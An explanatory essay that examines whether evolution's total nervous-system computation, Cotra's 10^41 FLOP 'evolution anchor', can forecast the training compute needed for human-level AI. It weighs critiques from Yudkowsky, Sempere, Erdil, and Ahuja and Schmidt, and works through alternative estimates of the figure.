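# Can the computation used by biological evolution tell us how much computation human-built general intelligence will need?

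## The claim, the forecast it attacks, and what the comparison needs

The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation that animal nervous systems carried out between the first neurons and modern humans. Some forecasters use it as a guide to how much computation engineers will need to build a machine with roughly human abilities. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) put it at about 10^41 operations. In February 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, summed up a case against using the number at all. He wrote that AI scientists working things out in laboratories and "nematodes getting eaten by other nematodes" are such different ways of designing things that it is crazy to estimate one from the other.

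Nematodes are roundworms, most of them tiny, and Cotra's calculation treats the average animal in evolutionary history as doing about as much computing as one of them. The worms are Alexander's own image, but the argument he was paraphrasing belongs to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), an imaginary dialogue between himself and several generations of forecasters, Yudkowsky argues that human engineers, and the programs they invent, will use up computation "so utterly differently from evolution" that comparing the two totals is pointless. This differs slightly from Alexander's claim because it is about the amount of computation used, and two design methods can differ in almost every way yet use about the same amount. Yudkowsky also claims that evolution's total was predictably too high. Even if so, the total could still serve as an upper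 bound, so the force of his objection depends largely on whether the forecaster wanted an upper bound or an estimate.

### What the numbers count

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a rate, like litres and litres per second. The amounts are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

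Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to train one AI model. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them over many examples until the model does its task well. Running the finished model is counted separately and takes far less computation. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the kind of medium-sized computer that can run the language model GPT-3 would have needed tens to hundreds of years to train it.

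Nature has the same two kinds of computation, one for running a brain and one for finding its design. A human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on Cotra's central estimate. Natural selection arrived at that brain only after trying out an enormous number of other nervous systems, and the evolution anchor counts everything they computed as search computation. The research group Epoch AI describes this as reading evolution as one very big search algorithm that eventually stumbled on the human brain. A single human brain would need 10^26 seconds, or about three billion billion years, to perform the 10^41 FLOP that the anchor assigns to the search.

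A biological anchor is any quantity that a forecaster takes from living things to guess the training compute of a human-level AI. It may be the computation needed to run a brain or the computation evolution used in its search, and in one case it is the size of the genome.

### From Moravec to Cotra

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early and well-known forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the whole brain performs 10^13 operations per second by extrapolating from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations were best understood. He then extended the historical trend in computer speed and concluded that supercomputers would reach that rate in about 2010, and that strong AI would arrive with them. The hardware forecast was nearly right, since Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year supercomputers reached that rate, but strong AI did not follow.

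Moravec had estimated how much computation it takes to run a brain. The natural repair is to estimate how much computation evolution used to find it, and Yudkowsky dates such an argument to "2006 or thereabouts". He attributes it only to somebody on the Internet, who added up the computations of every brain that existed before modern humans, got about 10^43 operations, and concluded that artificial general intelligence was not coming any time soon. Yudkowsky says in a note that he remembers the figure only as ten to the forty-something. His use of 10^43 is probably why Alexander's essay, just before it discusses nematodes, gives that number as if it were Cotra's, although her own total is 10^41.

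Cotra wrote her report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety and wanted to know how much time there was. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and she treated human-level ability as roughly sufficient for that. She asked how much training compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020. Later improvements in method, or algorithmic progress, entered the model separately, as did the falling price of computation and the growing willingness to pay for it. Nobody could answer the first question directly. So Cotra set up six hypotheses, each with its own biological anchor, and gave each a probability:

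| Hypothesis | Where the figure comes from | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | about 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | about 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
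| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback over hours or days | about 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback over months or years | about 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems computed, from the first neurons to humans | about 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is larger than all six predict | no figure | 10% |

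The genome hypothesis and the three neural network hypotheses share a formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in one subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person would in a second. Cotra puts it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K and α fitted to how existing models behave. α is about 0.8, so the number of examples needed grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. H is the horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Alexander gives the examples of a slot machine, which shows a result in a second, and starting a company, which may take ten years to show one. Cotra named H as her biggest source of uncertainty for these models, and her short and long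 horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude.

The lifetime and evolution hypotheses give a total directly, without using the formula. Evolution also has some influence on the genome and long-horizon rows, because Cotra thought a useful AI might need abilities that natural selection had shaped with feedback as slow as a human generation. Only the evolution row uses the total computation done by all nervous systems, which she estimated by multiplying the time since the first neurons by a guess at how much computing all animals did at any one moment.

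### Three uses of evolution's total

E is evolution's total compute, R is the training compute that engineers will actually need, and c is the number of FLOP of evolution's search that achieve as much as one FLOP of engineers' search. So R = E / c. If the two searches are equally efficient, c is 1 and engineers need 10^41 FLOP. If c is 10^10, they need 10^31, the median of the short-horizon row. If engineers search a thousand times less efficiently than natural selection did, c is 10^-3 and they need 10^44.

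A forecaster can use E as a point estimate by assuming that c is close to 1. The evolution hypothesis in Cotra's report does this, on the assumption that human designs and training methods will turn out about as efficient as natural selection. She did not think it was the best anchor, so she gave it only 10% of the weight. Even assuming it was the best, she used a wide distribution around 10^41, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side. A point estimate can mislead by being too high or too low. If c is really a million, for example, anyone who trusts the estimate will wait for a million times more computation than the job needs.

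The second use is as a soft upper bound, a figure that R will probably fall below, and Cotra relied on the number much more heavily here. She put about 90% on evolution's total computation, or less, being enough with the methods of 2020, though she thought a figure nearer 75% was defensible. For the remaining 10% she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century, so this judgement caps her whole forecast for 2100 at about 90%. Alexander, who found the calculation bizarre, accepted in Astral Codex Ten that evolution's total might matter "as an extreme upper bound". Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended the entire method in similar terms in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific weaknesses people had raised with him. The bound holds if c is at least 1, whether c is 10 or 10^15,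 which is a much weaker requirement than an estimate places on c.

E can also be a reason to spread probability widely, since forecasters who favour a figure much lower than 10^41 may take it as a reason to be less sure. Cotra told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021) that her model's estimate of training compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. The computation of one human upbringing (10^24 FLOP, before any adjustment) and that of all evolution are already 17 orders apart.

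This third use has two versions, which are easy to confuse. In the first, the forecaster keeps E as the centre and widens the interval around it. A character called Humbali does this in Yudkowsky's dialogue. After learning that Moravec estimated the wrong thing, he proposes wider intervals with the median still at 10^43. This implicitly assumes that c is as likely to be below 1 as above it, and Yudkowsky rejects the move outright. In the second version, the forecaster treats E as one distant possibility among several and gives it a little weight because the requirement might conceivably be that large. This needs no view about the middle of the distribution, but it does need some reason to think that E is related to R. Otherwise there is no more reason to give weight to 10^41 than to any other large number.

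### Five conditions

The comparison between the two searches may need as many as five things to be true.

1. The count measures the work the search did. Adding up what nervous systems computed makes sense if running them was the main expense of the search. The sum takes in plenty of animals that were nobody's ancestor (Alexander wonders whether Australia's marsupials were strictly necessary), and it may leave things out as well. Cotra mentions the precursors of true neurons, and the possibility that for very small early animals the cost of simulating their DNA would exceed the cost of simulating their nerves. There are other ways to count, too: Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, offer an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

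2. Costs outside the brain are small, or the total includes them. Evolution had a planet to work with, free of charge. Weather, food, bodies and predators settled which animals bred, and a programmer who wanted to repeat the process would have to pay for simulating some of that. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* presses this objection. Ignoring the environment seems reasonable for anchors that assume training like today's, on stored text or a simple video game, and much harder to justify when the thing to be reproduced is natural selection.

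3. Forecasters know the conversion factor, or at least its direction. Cotra lists some ways to beat evolution. Animal populations are as large as their surroundings can feed, which is probably far more than an economical search would use, and in the wild a good design often dies by accident, where an engineer could set it a cleaner test. She also expected some machine learning researchers to take the opposite view and say that engineers would need substantially more computation than evolution did.

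4. The AI quantity in the comparison plays the role evolution played. Evolution produced a genome, and each brain that grew from it then spent a lifetime learning. An AI project has a final training run, a long trail of smaller runs that came before it, and the thinking of the people who designed them all. Cotra sets evolution's total against the training compute of one model. Yudkowsky, when he says that the two sides use computation differently, counts the engineers racking their brains as part of the AI side.

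5. Earth's history was not unusually lucky. The figure of 10^41 records one search that succeeded. Suppose that intelligence appears on only one in a thousand planets like this one. The typical cost of finding it would then be nearer 10^44, and yet the people doing the sum would still live on a planet where the search had worked, because the other planets have nobody to do sums. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that comes from where the observers are.

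The three uses draw on these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Point estimate | Soft upper bound | Reason for a wide spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count measures the search | Needed; an error either way matters | The count may be too high but not much too low | Needed only to within the width of the spread |
| Outside costs are small or counted | Needed | Needed, unless savings elsewhere cover them | If doubtful, the upper end moves out |
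| Conversion factor | Its value | Its direction | A rough range |
| The AI quantity plays evolution's role | Needed | The AI side must not include large jobs that evolution's total omits | Enough overlap for E to be informative |
| Earth was not unusually lucky | Needed | Needed, unless savings elsewhere cover it | If doubtful, the upper end moves out |

The "unless" in the middle column is there because the conditions can make up for one another. Let W be the cost of everything outside the brains and L the number of Earth-like histories it typically takes to get one success. If the AI quantity does play evolution's role, and c now compares engineering with the whole of evolution's search, outside costs included, then roughly

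R = L × (E + W) / c

and R stays below E as long as c is at least L × (1 + W/E). Say the surroundings cost 99 times as much to simulate as the brains, and success takes a thousand planets. Evolution's total is then still an upper bound, provided that engineers search at least 100,000 times as efficiently as natural selection did. A point estimate needs actual values for L, W and c, or at least for the combination of them in the formula. Someone who only wants a wide spread can make do with a range for each, but the ranges pile up: three orders of magnitude of doubt about luck and ten about the conversion factor can leave as many as thirteen in the answer.

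## How evolution's computation is counted

Cotra got 10^41 by multiplying three round numbers: the seconds since the first neurons appeared, the number of animals alive at any one time, and the computation an average animal's nervous system does each second.

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

By Cotra's last two numbers, the world's animals performed 10^25 FLOP in every second of evolutionary history. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed the calculation in 2023, quote an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that year, which equals about two seconds of the animals' computation.

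### The three inputs

Time is the most certain of the three. Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra assumed that nervous systems are about as old as the animal kingdom. She took that age, about 600 million years, from TimeTree, an online database of when groups of organisms diverged. A tenfold error in this date would put the first neurons either after the dinosaurs died out or before the Earth formed. In seconds, 600 million years is 1.9 × 10^16, which she rounded down to 10^16.

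Cotra based her estimate of the number of animals on nematodes, which are extremely common. Estimates of their population ranged from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took the middle, 10^21. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019) used 6,759 soil samples to calculate that about 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes live in the top 15 centimetres of the world's soil. More live in deeper soil and the seabed, so 10^21 looks reasonable for the present day. Whether it was right 500 million years ago is unknown. Cotra assumed that the numbers of very small animals have stayed roughly the same since then, but for the first hundred million years or so of that period there was hardly any soil on land.

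The computing done by each animal is much harder to estimate. Biologists have mapped the nervous system of the best-studied nematode, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, cell by cell. It has 302 neurons and several thousand synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes a signal to another. Cotra's figure of 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode therefore works out at one or two operations per synapse per second. Her figure for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, works out at between one and ten, since the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The two figures are therefore consistent if computation is proportional to the number of synapses.

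The estimates disagree if computation scales with the number of neurons. A human brain has a little under 10^11 neurons, which works out to about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, the worm's 302 neurons would do 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s, and evolution's total would be 3 × 10^43 FLOP. (This is close to the 10^43 that Yudkowsky remembered, but the two calculations are unrelated.) The number of synapses seems a better guide, because most of the computation in simulating a nervous system goes into the effects of signals crossing synapses.

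These calculations treat a nematode as the average animal. Cotra justified this by comparing the total computation of nematodes and humans. Today's nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, and seven billion humans perform nearly as much, about 7 × 10^24. But humans have been numerous for a very short time. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If they lived 30 years each, their brains performed about 10^35 FLOP altogether, a millionth of the evolutionary total. The evolution anchor is therefore almost entirely an estimate of computation by worms or similarly simple animals. Nematodes belong to a separate branch of the animal kingdom and aren't human ancestors, but Cotra used them as a model of what those ancestors were like for most of the period counted.

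Counting insects may raise this estimate. A common rough estimate is that 10^19 insects are alive at once, and a fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. If the fly is typical, and each synapse again performs one operation per second, then insects do 5 × 10^26 FLOP/s, fifty times as much as nematodes. Insects have existed for around 400 million years, which would bring the total to about 6 × 10^42 FLOP. This calculation is at least as rough as Cotra's, but it suggests that most of the computation happened in animals somewhat larger than a worm.

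The estimate for the human brain is very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the figures in Joseph Carlsmith's report, which Cotra relied on, run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the worm's figure has to change whenever the human one does, evolution's total changes too.

| Change to the calculation | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| 600 million years, without the rounding | 2 × 10^41 |
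| 10^20 animals, or 10^22 | 10^40, or 10^42 |
| Only the 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes in surface soil | 4 × 10^40 |
| Insects added, at one operation per synapse per second | about 6 × 10^42 |
| Worm scaled down from the human brain by neurons | 3 × 10^43 |
| Lowest or highest estimate for the human brain, with the worm scaled in step | 10^38, or 7 × 10^47 |

Biologists can measure dates and populations, and changing them shifts the total by about an order of magnitude. Changing the operations per second can shift it much further. This uncertainty comes from expressing nerve activity in a unit designed for computers and has little to do with evolution, so it would remain even if we knew exactly how many worms had ever lived. Cotra's standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude covers every row except the very top of the last one.

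### Births, deaths and nerve activity

Counting nerve activity is somewhat odd, because natural selection works through births and deaths. A worm's nerve activity affects the next generation only through the number of offspring the worm leaves. So one could count evolution's work in lives instead. If a worm lives about twelve days, or 10^6 seconds, then 10^21 worms at a time over 10^16 seconds makes 10^31 lives. The evolution anchor counts 10^10 FLOP for each life, but each life contributes only one result to selection, the worm's number of offspring.

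Re-running evolution on a computer would still require the 10^10 FLOP for each worm. To find out which of a million worm genomes should breed, a programmer would have to simulate each worm among food and dangers, computing what its nervous system does from moment to moment until it has bred or died. Copying a genome would take about a hundredth as much computation as running the worm's nervous system, assuming one operation for each of the roughly 10^8 letters of *C. elegans* DNA. Counting only the nervous system's computation is therefore a reasonable way to measure the computation needed to test designs by letting them live, provided that the other parts of the test need little computation.

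A programmer could save some of this computation by stopping a trial once a worm was clearly failing, or by skipping the hours in which nothing happened to it. But Cotra's estimate also leaves out processes that don't rely on nerves, and including them would raise the total. Small animals' cells fight infections, repair damage and respond to chemicals, and their bodies grow from DNA. All of this helps determine which animals breed.

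### The world around the animals

The nerve count also leaves out the computation needed to simulate what each worm sensed. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that nobody can compute how neurons behave without also computing what they respond to. For example, a program that learns Go by playing has to keep track of the board as well as run the player. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post, agreed that counting only the neurons that fired probably saves orders of magnitude of computation, but said that you can't know which ones will fire without first computing their surroundings.

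Sempere gave two widely separated examples instead of an estimate. The game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while simulating an Earth-sized planet with a realistic atmosphere might be far beyond any existing supercomputer. He mentions a £1.2 billion machine, built only for weather and climate work, that does 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated totals for examples like these by assuming the hardware ran for all of evolutionary history. They got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for *Minecraft* and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for an older atmospheric simulator. By the same method, Sempere's weather machine would come to 6 × 10^32 FLOP. All three totals are more than 100 million times smaller than 10^41 FLOP.

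But they are all amounts of computation for simulating one copy of a coarse world. An atmospheric model divides the air into boxes kilometres across, but a nematode spends its life in a few centimetres of soil. The total computation for the environment depends on how much detail the animals need and how many of them can share one copy.

One reader replied to Sempere's post with a calculation of how detailed the simulated world could be without noticeably adding to the total computation. If the animals' nerves take 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, adding 4 × 10^24 for their surroundings leaves the total at 10^25 when rounded to the nearest power of ten. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, the addition comes to nearly 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or about 10^12 for a plot ten metres by ten. The reader took that to be roughly what a high-end graphics card can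 do, and thought it probably enough for a very detailed physical simulation.

This allowance is smaller than it sounds, because each plot would hold about 200 million worms. Dividing the same computation among them leaves each worm about 4,000 FLOP/s, less than its own nervous system uses. Giving every worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would take 10^32 FLOP per simulated second and bring the total to 10^48 FLOP. The reader also calculated this, but didn't think worms mattered that much and preferred to divide the computation among ten billion human-sized animals. Each would then get about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photographic graphics in real time. The environment therefore needs either 0.4 times or ten million times as much computation as the nerves, depending on whether computation is allotted per plot or per worm.

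The simulation would need less computation if the planet were a tenth of the size, with more of it habitable, and if the program did most of its computing where there are animals and little where there are none. The reader guessed that such changes might reduce the computation needed by six orders of magnitude. Some of them cause problems. Worms, water and weather move between plots of land, so the program can't simulate the plots separately. When an animal arrives in a place that was empty, that place still needs a plausible state, and storing the state of every empty place takes memory.

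Cotra decided against adding a separate term for the environment's computation, even for a model that has to act in a simulated world. She noted that programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games do. These programs still play imperfectly, so larger ones could do better at the same games, and she saw no reason for the computation used by environments to grow faster than that used by agents. Where several agents have to interact, they can be copies of one model. On this view, including the environment would at most roughly double the total computation.

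That argument is persuasive for big brains. Running a human brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s, takes two thousand times as much computation as running *Minecraft*. But *Minecraft* takes fifty million times as much as a nematode's nervous system, at 10^4 FLOP/s. The surroundings account for a larger share of the computation when the animal is smaller, and almost all of the 10^41 FLOP comes from very small animals. The problem is reduced somewhat because many worms can share one patch of soil, and because much of any animal's environment is other animals, whose nerves are already in the sum, though their bodies are not.

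Misha Yagudin, who also discussed the post with Sempere, said that how much a forecaster should change their mind depends on how much computation the environment adds. In his view, an extra 10% is within the model's precision. If the environment multiplies the total by ten, the report is mistaken, and if by 10^10, "that's a disaster". He expected AI to need less computation than evolution anyway. Sempere recommended only small changes to forecasts, from about 0.1% for somebody who gives the evolution anchor little thought to about 10% for somebody who moves all of Cotra's weight on it to much later dates.

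Ahuja and Schmidt had set out to make a better estimate using a method Sempere had proposed, which was to work out the crudest world in which natural selection might still produce intelligence, then estimate the computation needed to simulate it. They spent about fifteen hours on the first step and gave up. A simulation could include only the detail that human senses can perceive, but microbes too small for our ancestors to see also shaped human evolution. It could cover a small region under a dome, but conditions inside would depend on the weather outside. It could skip the long periods in which nothing relevant happened, but that would require knowing which periods those were. They also came to think that success would have defeated the purpose, because the evolution anchor is attractive for referring to something that really happened, while a minimal world is a guess about what might have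 been enough.

So they collected other people's criticisms instead and recorded how each would change the figure. The objections about the environment would all raise it. So would the possibility that Earth was lucky, which by Erdil's estimate could add up to six orders of magnitude, and the suspicion that evolution chose from a wider range of designs than engineers know how to describe. Marius Hobbhahn, by contrast, argues that evolutionary search is inefficient, and he would cut the anchor's weight to 3%. Several of these criticisms came without numbers, so their combined effect can't be calculated.

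Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report, as Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, has the most complete account of what is missing. She names three ingredients that a re-run of evolution would need besides the nerves:

- a complex environment that resembles the Earth over the course of evolution
- a way to connect brains to that environment, which means simulating enough of a body to sense things and act on them
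- a space of possible brain designs comparable to the one that evolution explored

Lin doubts that simulating the environment would be a technical obstacle, given what virtual reality can already do, but she thinks it could take a significant share of the total computation. Simulating bodies would also take computation, and a programmer with enough of it could simulate both.

The space of designs is different because nobody knows how to write it down. Brains have tangled wiring in which signals run backwards as well as forwards, their connections follow more complicated rules than those of artificial networks, and their structure changes during life. Evolution worked without a description of this space, by varying DNA that chemistry then turned into brains. A programmer must either simulate that chemistry, which could take far more computation than simulating the nerves, or choose a simpler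 set of designs and hope that it includes a general intelligence. If it doesn't, searching the set will fail whether the search uses 10^41 FLOP or 10^50. Lin suggests measuring the size of the space and then estimating how much computation various search methods would need, with a brute-force search of the whole space as an upper limit, but nobody has yet done this.

### Sunlight and atoms

Ege Erdil approached the total from physics, without counting any animals. He treated the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight and asked how much it could have computed. Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information:

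energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 K, about the temperature of empty space, the minimum is 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which would pay for 10^47 erasures. Erdil then took off several rough factors:

- 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
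- 4 to 5, because real physical systems don't get near Landauer's minimum
- 2 to 3, because most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution
- 2, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 K, where each erasure costs a hundred times more

He estimated 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The lowest and highest values for the deductions give a range of 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt observe that the estimate has a solid starting point, because physicists know how much sunlight the Earth gets. It's less clear what the estimate measures. It includes nerve activity, but it may also include processes such as a leaf rotting or a population losing a gene. Ahuja and Schmidt interpret it as all nerve activity plus a sizeable surplus, which would make it a safer upper limit than Cotra's sum for the same quantity. They add that it doesn't cover what it would take to simulate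 an environment, because a simulation can use far more energy than the process it imitates.

They also thought Landauer's principle allowed too much computation per joule, so they replaced it with the rate at which a human turns energy into computation. This gave an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the brain's energy consumption, and 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the whole body's food intake. Their best guesses were about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37 FLOP, respectively. They reasoned that a joule used inside a person surely supports more information processing than an average joule of sunlight, since about half of sunlight never reaches the ground.

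The premise seems right, but it doesn't lead to numbers this low. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Multiplying that by the Earth's energy budget over a billion years gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Erdil's deductions had already brought his imaginary computer down to roughly the efficiency of a brain, so replacing it with a real brain should change little. Getting from 2 × 10^47 to 6 × 10^40 also requires counting less than a millionth of the sunlight or assuming a far less capable brain. Plants capture about a thousandth of the sunlight, which would leave the total near 10^44. Ahuja and Schmidt posted their summary as a draft and warned that they might not have checked all of it. Their bounds need further argument before anyone relies on them in place of 10^41.

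The energy method is more useful as a check on Cotra's estimate. At the efficiency of a human brain, her 10^25 FLOP/s would need about 2 × 10^11 watts, and the Earth takes in about 10^17 watts of sunlight. Sunlight could easily have supplied her worms with that much power, but the check rules out very little because sunlight could also have supplied enough for a total thousands of times larger.

The largest figure in Ahuja and Schmidt's collection is 10^60 FLOP, from a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. The blogger argues that DNA is what changes in evolution, so a true upper bound has to include computation at the level of molecules. The calculation assumes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover all other life and its surroundings, and allows one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary and one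 FLOP per atom per second much too low, since atoms affect one another and the computation needed grows faster than their number. Standard molecular simulations advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), so even one operation per atom per step would add fifteen orders of magnitude to the estimate.

Erdil's and Meandering Moose's estimates for the same planet differ by at least fifteen orders of magnitude. Both can be roughly right, because a program that simulates a drop of water has to calculate where the molecules will go next, which the water itself doesn't do. At Landauer's minimum energy per erasure at 3 K, all the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10^56 bit erasures in a billion years. An ordinary computer running on that energy therefore couldn't finish even the less demanding version of the molecular simulation in the time that evolution took.

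| Total (FLOP) | What it covers | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 (Ahuja and Schmidt) | Sunlight, converted at the efficiency of a human body or brain | How much could the Earth have computed, if it was no more efficient than people are? |
| 10^41 (Cotra) | All nerve activity | What would it cost to run every nervous system, if their surroundings came free? |
| 10^45 (Erdil) | Sunlight, converted by Landauer's principle and then reduced | How much information processing of any kind could the Earth have done? |
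| 10^48 (reader's reply to Sempere) | Nerve activity, with a small graphics card for each worm | What would a re-run cost if every worm had detailed surroundings of its own? |
| 10^60 (Meandering Moose) | Every atom of living things and their surroundings | What would a physically faithful copy cost? |

An engineer considering copying natural selection needs to know how much computation a re-run would take, so the relevant rows are Cotra's and the reader's. The true amount could fall anywhere between them, or even below Cotra's, because the engineer would probably start by leaving out most of the worms.

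## The argument that the two searches use computation too differently

Yudkowsky's objection applies equally to every figure in that table, because it doesn't depend on how carefully anyone counts. In his dialogue he tells the forecaster of 2006, who had arrived at 10^43, that the number is "just not a relevant fact". He doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to come to this:

1. How much computation it takes to build a general AI depends on how much the builders know about building one.
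2. Natural selection works without any such knowledge, so its total is at best the amount that a completely ignorant builder would need.
3. Nobody knows how fast that amount falls as knowledge grows.
4. Evolution's total therefore doesn't tell us what builders who know something will need.

The conclusion follows, but it shows only that evolution's total computation doesn't determine how much human-built general intelligence will need. The total could still be some evidence about that amount. To show that it is no evidence at all, Yudkowsky needs a further argument, and he offers a comparison with electric power and a proverb about keys and locks.

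### The three-factor model

The premises come from a model that Yudkowsky first uses against Moravec. In it, the date of general AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power people have, which has grown steadily enough to plot
- how much they know about cognition and algorithms, which also grows, though nobody has a good way to plot it
- how much computing power the job takes at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing"

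Yudkowsky is confident that available hardware will eventually meet the requirement, because hardware is growing while the requirement falls. But he thinks that not knowing even one factor is enough to ruin a forecast of the date. He compares this to his joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were known to be true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum IQ.

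To put this in the earlier notation, let R(k) be the training compute that engineers need when their knowledge is k. Evolution's total, E, is then R(0), or the nearest thing to it that we have, and the conversion factor is

c = R(0) / R(k)

So Yudkowsky's third factor and the forecaster's conversion factor are the same unknown, c. A forecaster can agree that nobody knows c and still give it a range. The model also implies that c can't be below 1 if knowledge only ever lowers the requirement.

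Cotra's forecast contains all three factors. For the evolution hypothesis, she assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two years, from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to a minimum of about 10^36 by 2100. Yudkowsky replies that engineers will switch to a different method "that eats computing power in a different way", rather than run the same one more efficiently. He thinks steady halving gives an absurd result when applied to the past. It implies that programmers restricted to the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program that needed only 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016.

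Evidence from chess partly supports him. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with her report, compared chess programs of different ages, and Astral Codex Ten reproduces his results. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, but more hardware basically never brings a 1995 program up to the standard of 2015. So for an ambitious enough target, an old method may not succeed with any feasible amount of computation, and it would be badly wrong to assume that new knowledge halves the computation required at a constant rate. This is less of a problem for evolution than for old chess programs, because natural selection, though an old method, did produce general intelligence.

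### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argues that reasoning from equal resource use proves too much, because if it works for computation, it should also work for energy. The brain uses 20 watts, so a general AI would also use 20 watts, and it would arrive once technology could supply a computer with that much. This is obviously wrong, since ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, drew about 150 kilowatts, enough for 7,500 brains.

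He thinks people recognize the mistake in the energy version only because they know a little about how brains and chips use energy. Brains get energy from food and use it to pump ions out of nerve fibres, while chips run current through transistors. Hardly anyone knows how a brain uses its computation, or how the first general AI will, so the same mistake about computation looks respectable. He adds that if you can foresee that learning the details would make the comparison look silly, you should already treat it as silly.

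This refutes the general rule that equal resources give equal results, but it doesn't show that every resource is as poor a guide as watts. It also puts too much emphasis on mechanism. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's central figure for the brain, on 700 watts. That is only about 35 times the power the brain uses, even though transistors work very differently from ion pumps. The ratio depends on Cotra's uncertain figure for the brain, but different mechanisms don't necessarily need very different amounts of power to do the same computation.

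Watts are useless for predicting when AI will arrive because the amount of computation engineers get from them has changed so much. ENIAC did about 5,000 additions a second. If an addition counts as one FLOP, an H100 gets about forty trillion times as much computation from each joule, an improvement of roughly 50% a year for 77 years. FLOPs have the same problem unless the ability engineers get from each one is more stable, and it doesn't seem to be. Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress, a study by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of about 70% a year.

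On this evidence, Yudkowsky's argument is stronger than his example suggests. A forecaster who assumes that a given capability will always take the same amount of FLOP will go wrong about as quickly as one who assumes the same about watts. Cotra avoided this mistake by including a term for algorithmic progress, but her forecast then depends on getting the rate of that progress right.

### When would a forecast from power be worth making?

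Karnofsky treated the 20-watt comparison as a serious question. In his reply to the dialogue, he described a world in which he would want to see a forecast based on power:

- There is a sensible way to leave out wasted power and count only what does useful computing.
- AI performance improves systematically as that kind of power use increases.
- AI systems have only recently come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use.
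- They are only now succeeding at tasks like vision and speech, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers never managed to reduce to rules.
- Insect-like abilities appeared at about the time that AI systems were using as much power as insects.
- No better measure with the same properties is available.

He thinks computation is the better measure, since extra power is useful mostly for the extra computation it allows. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match how well the brain uses computation than how well it uses power. He would still treat the result as one tool among several.

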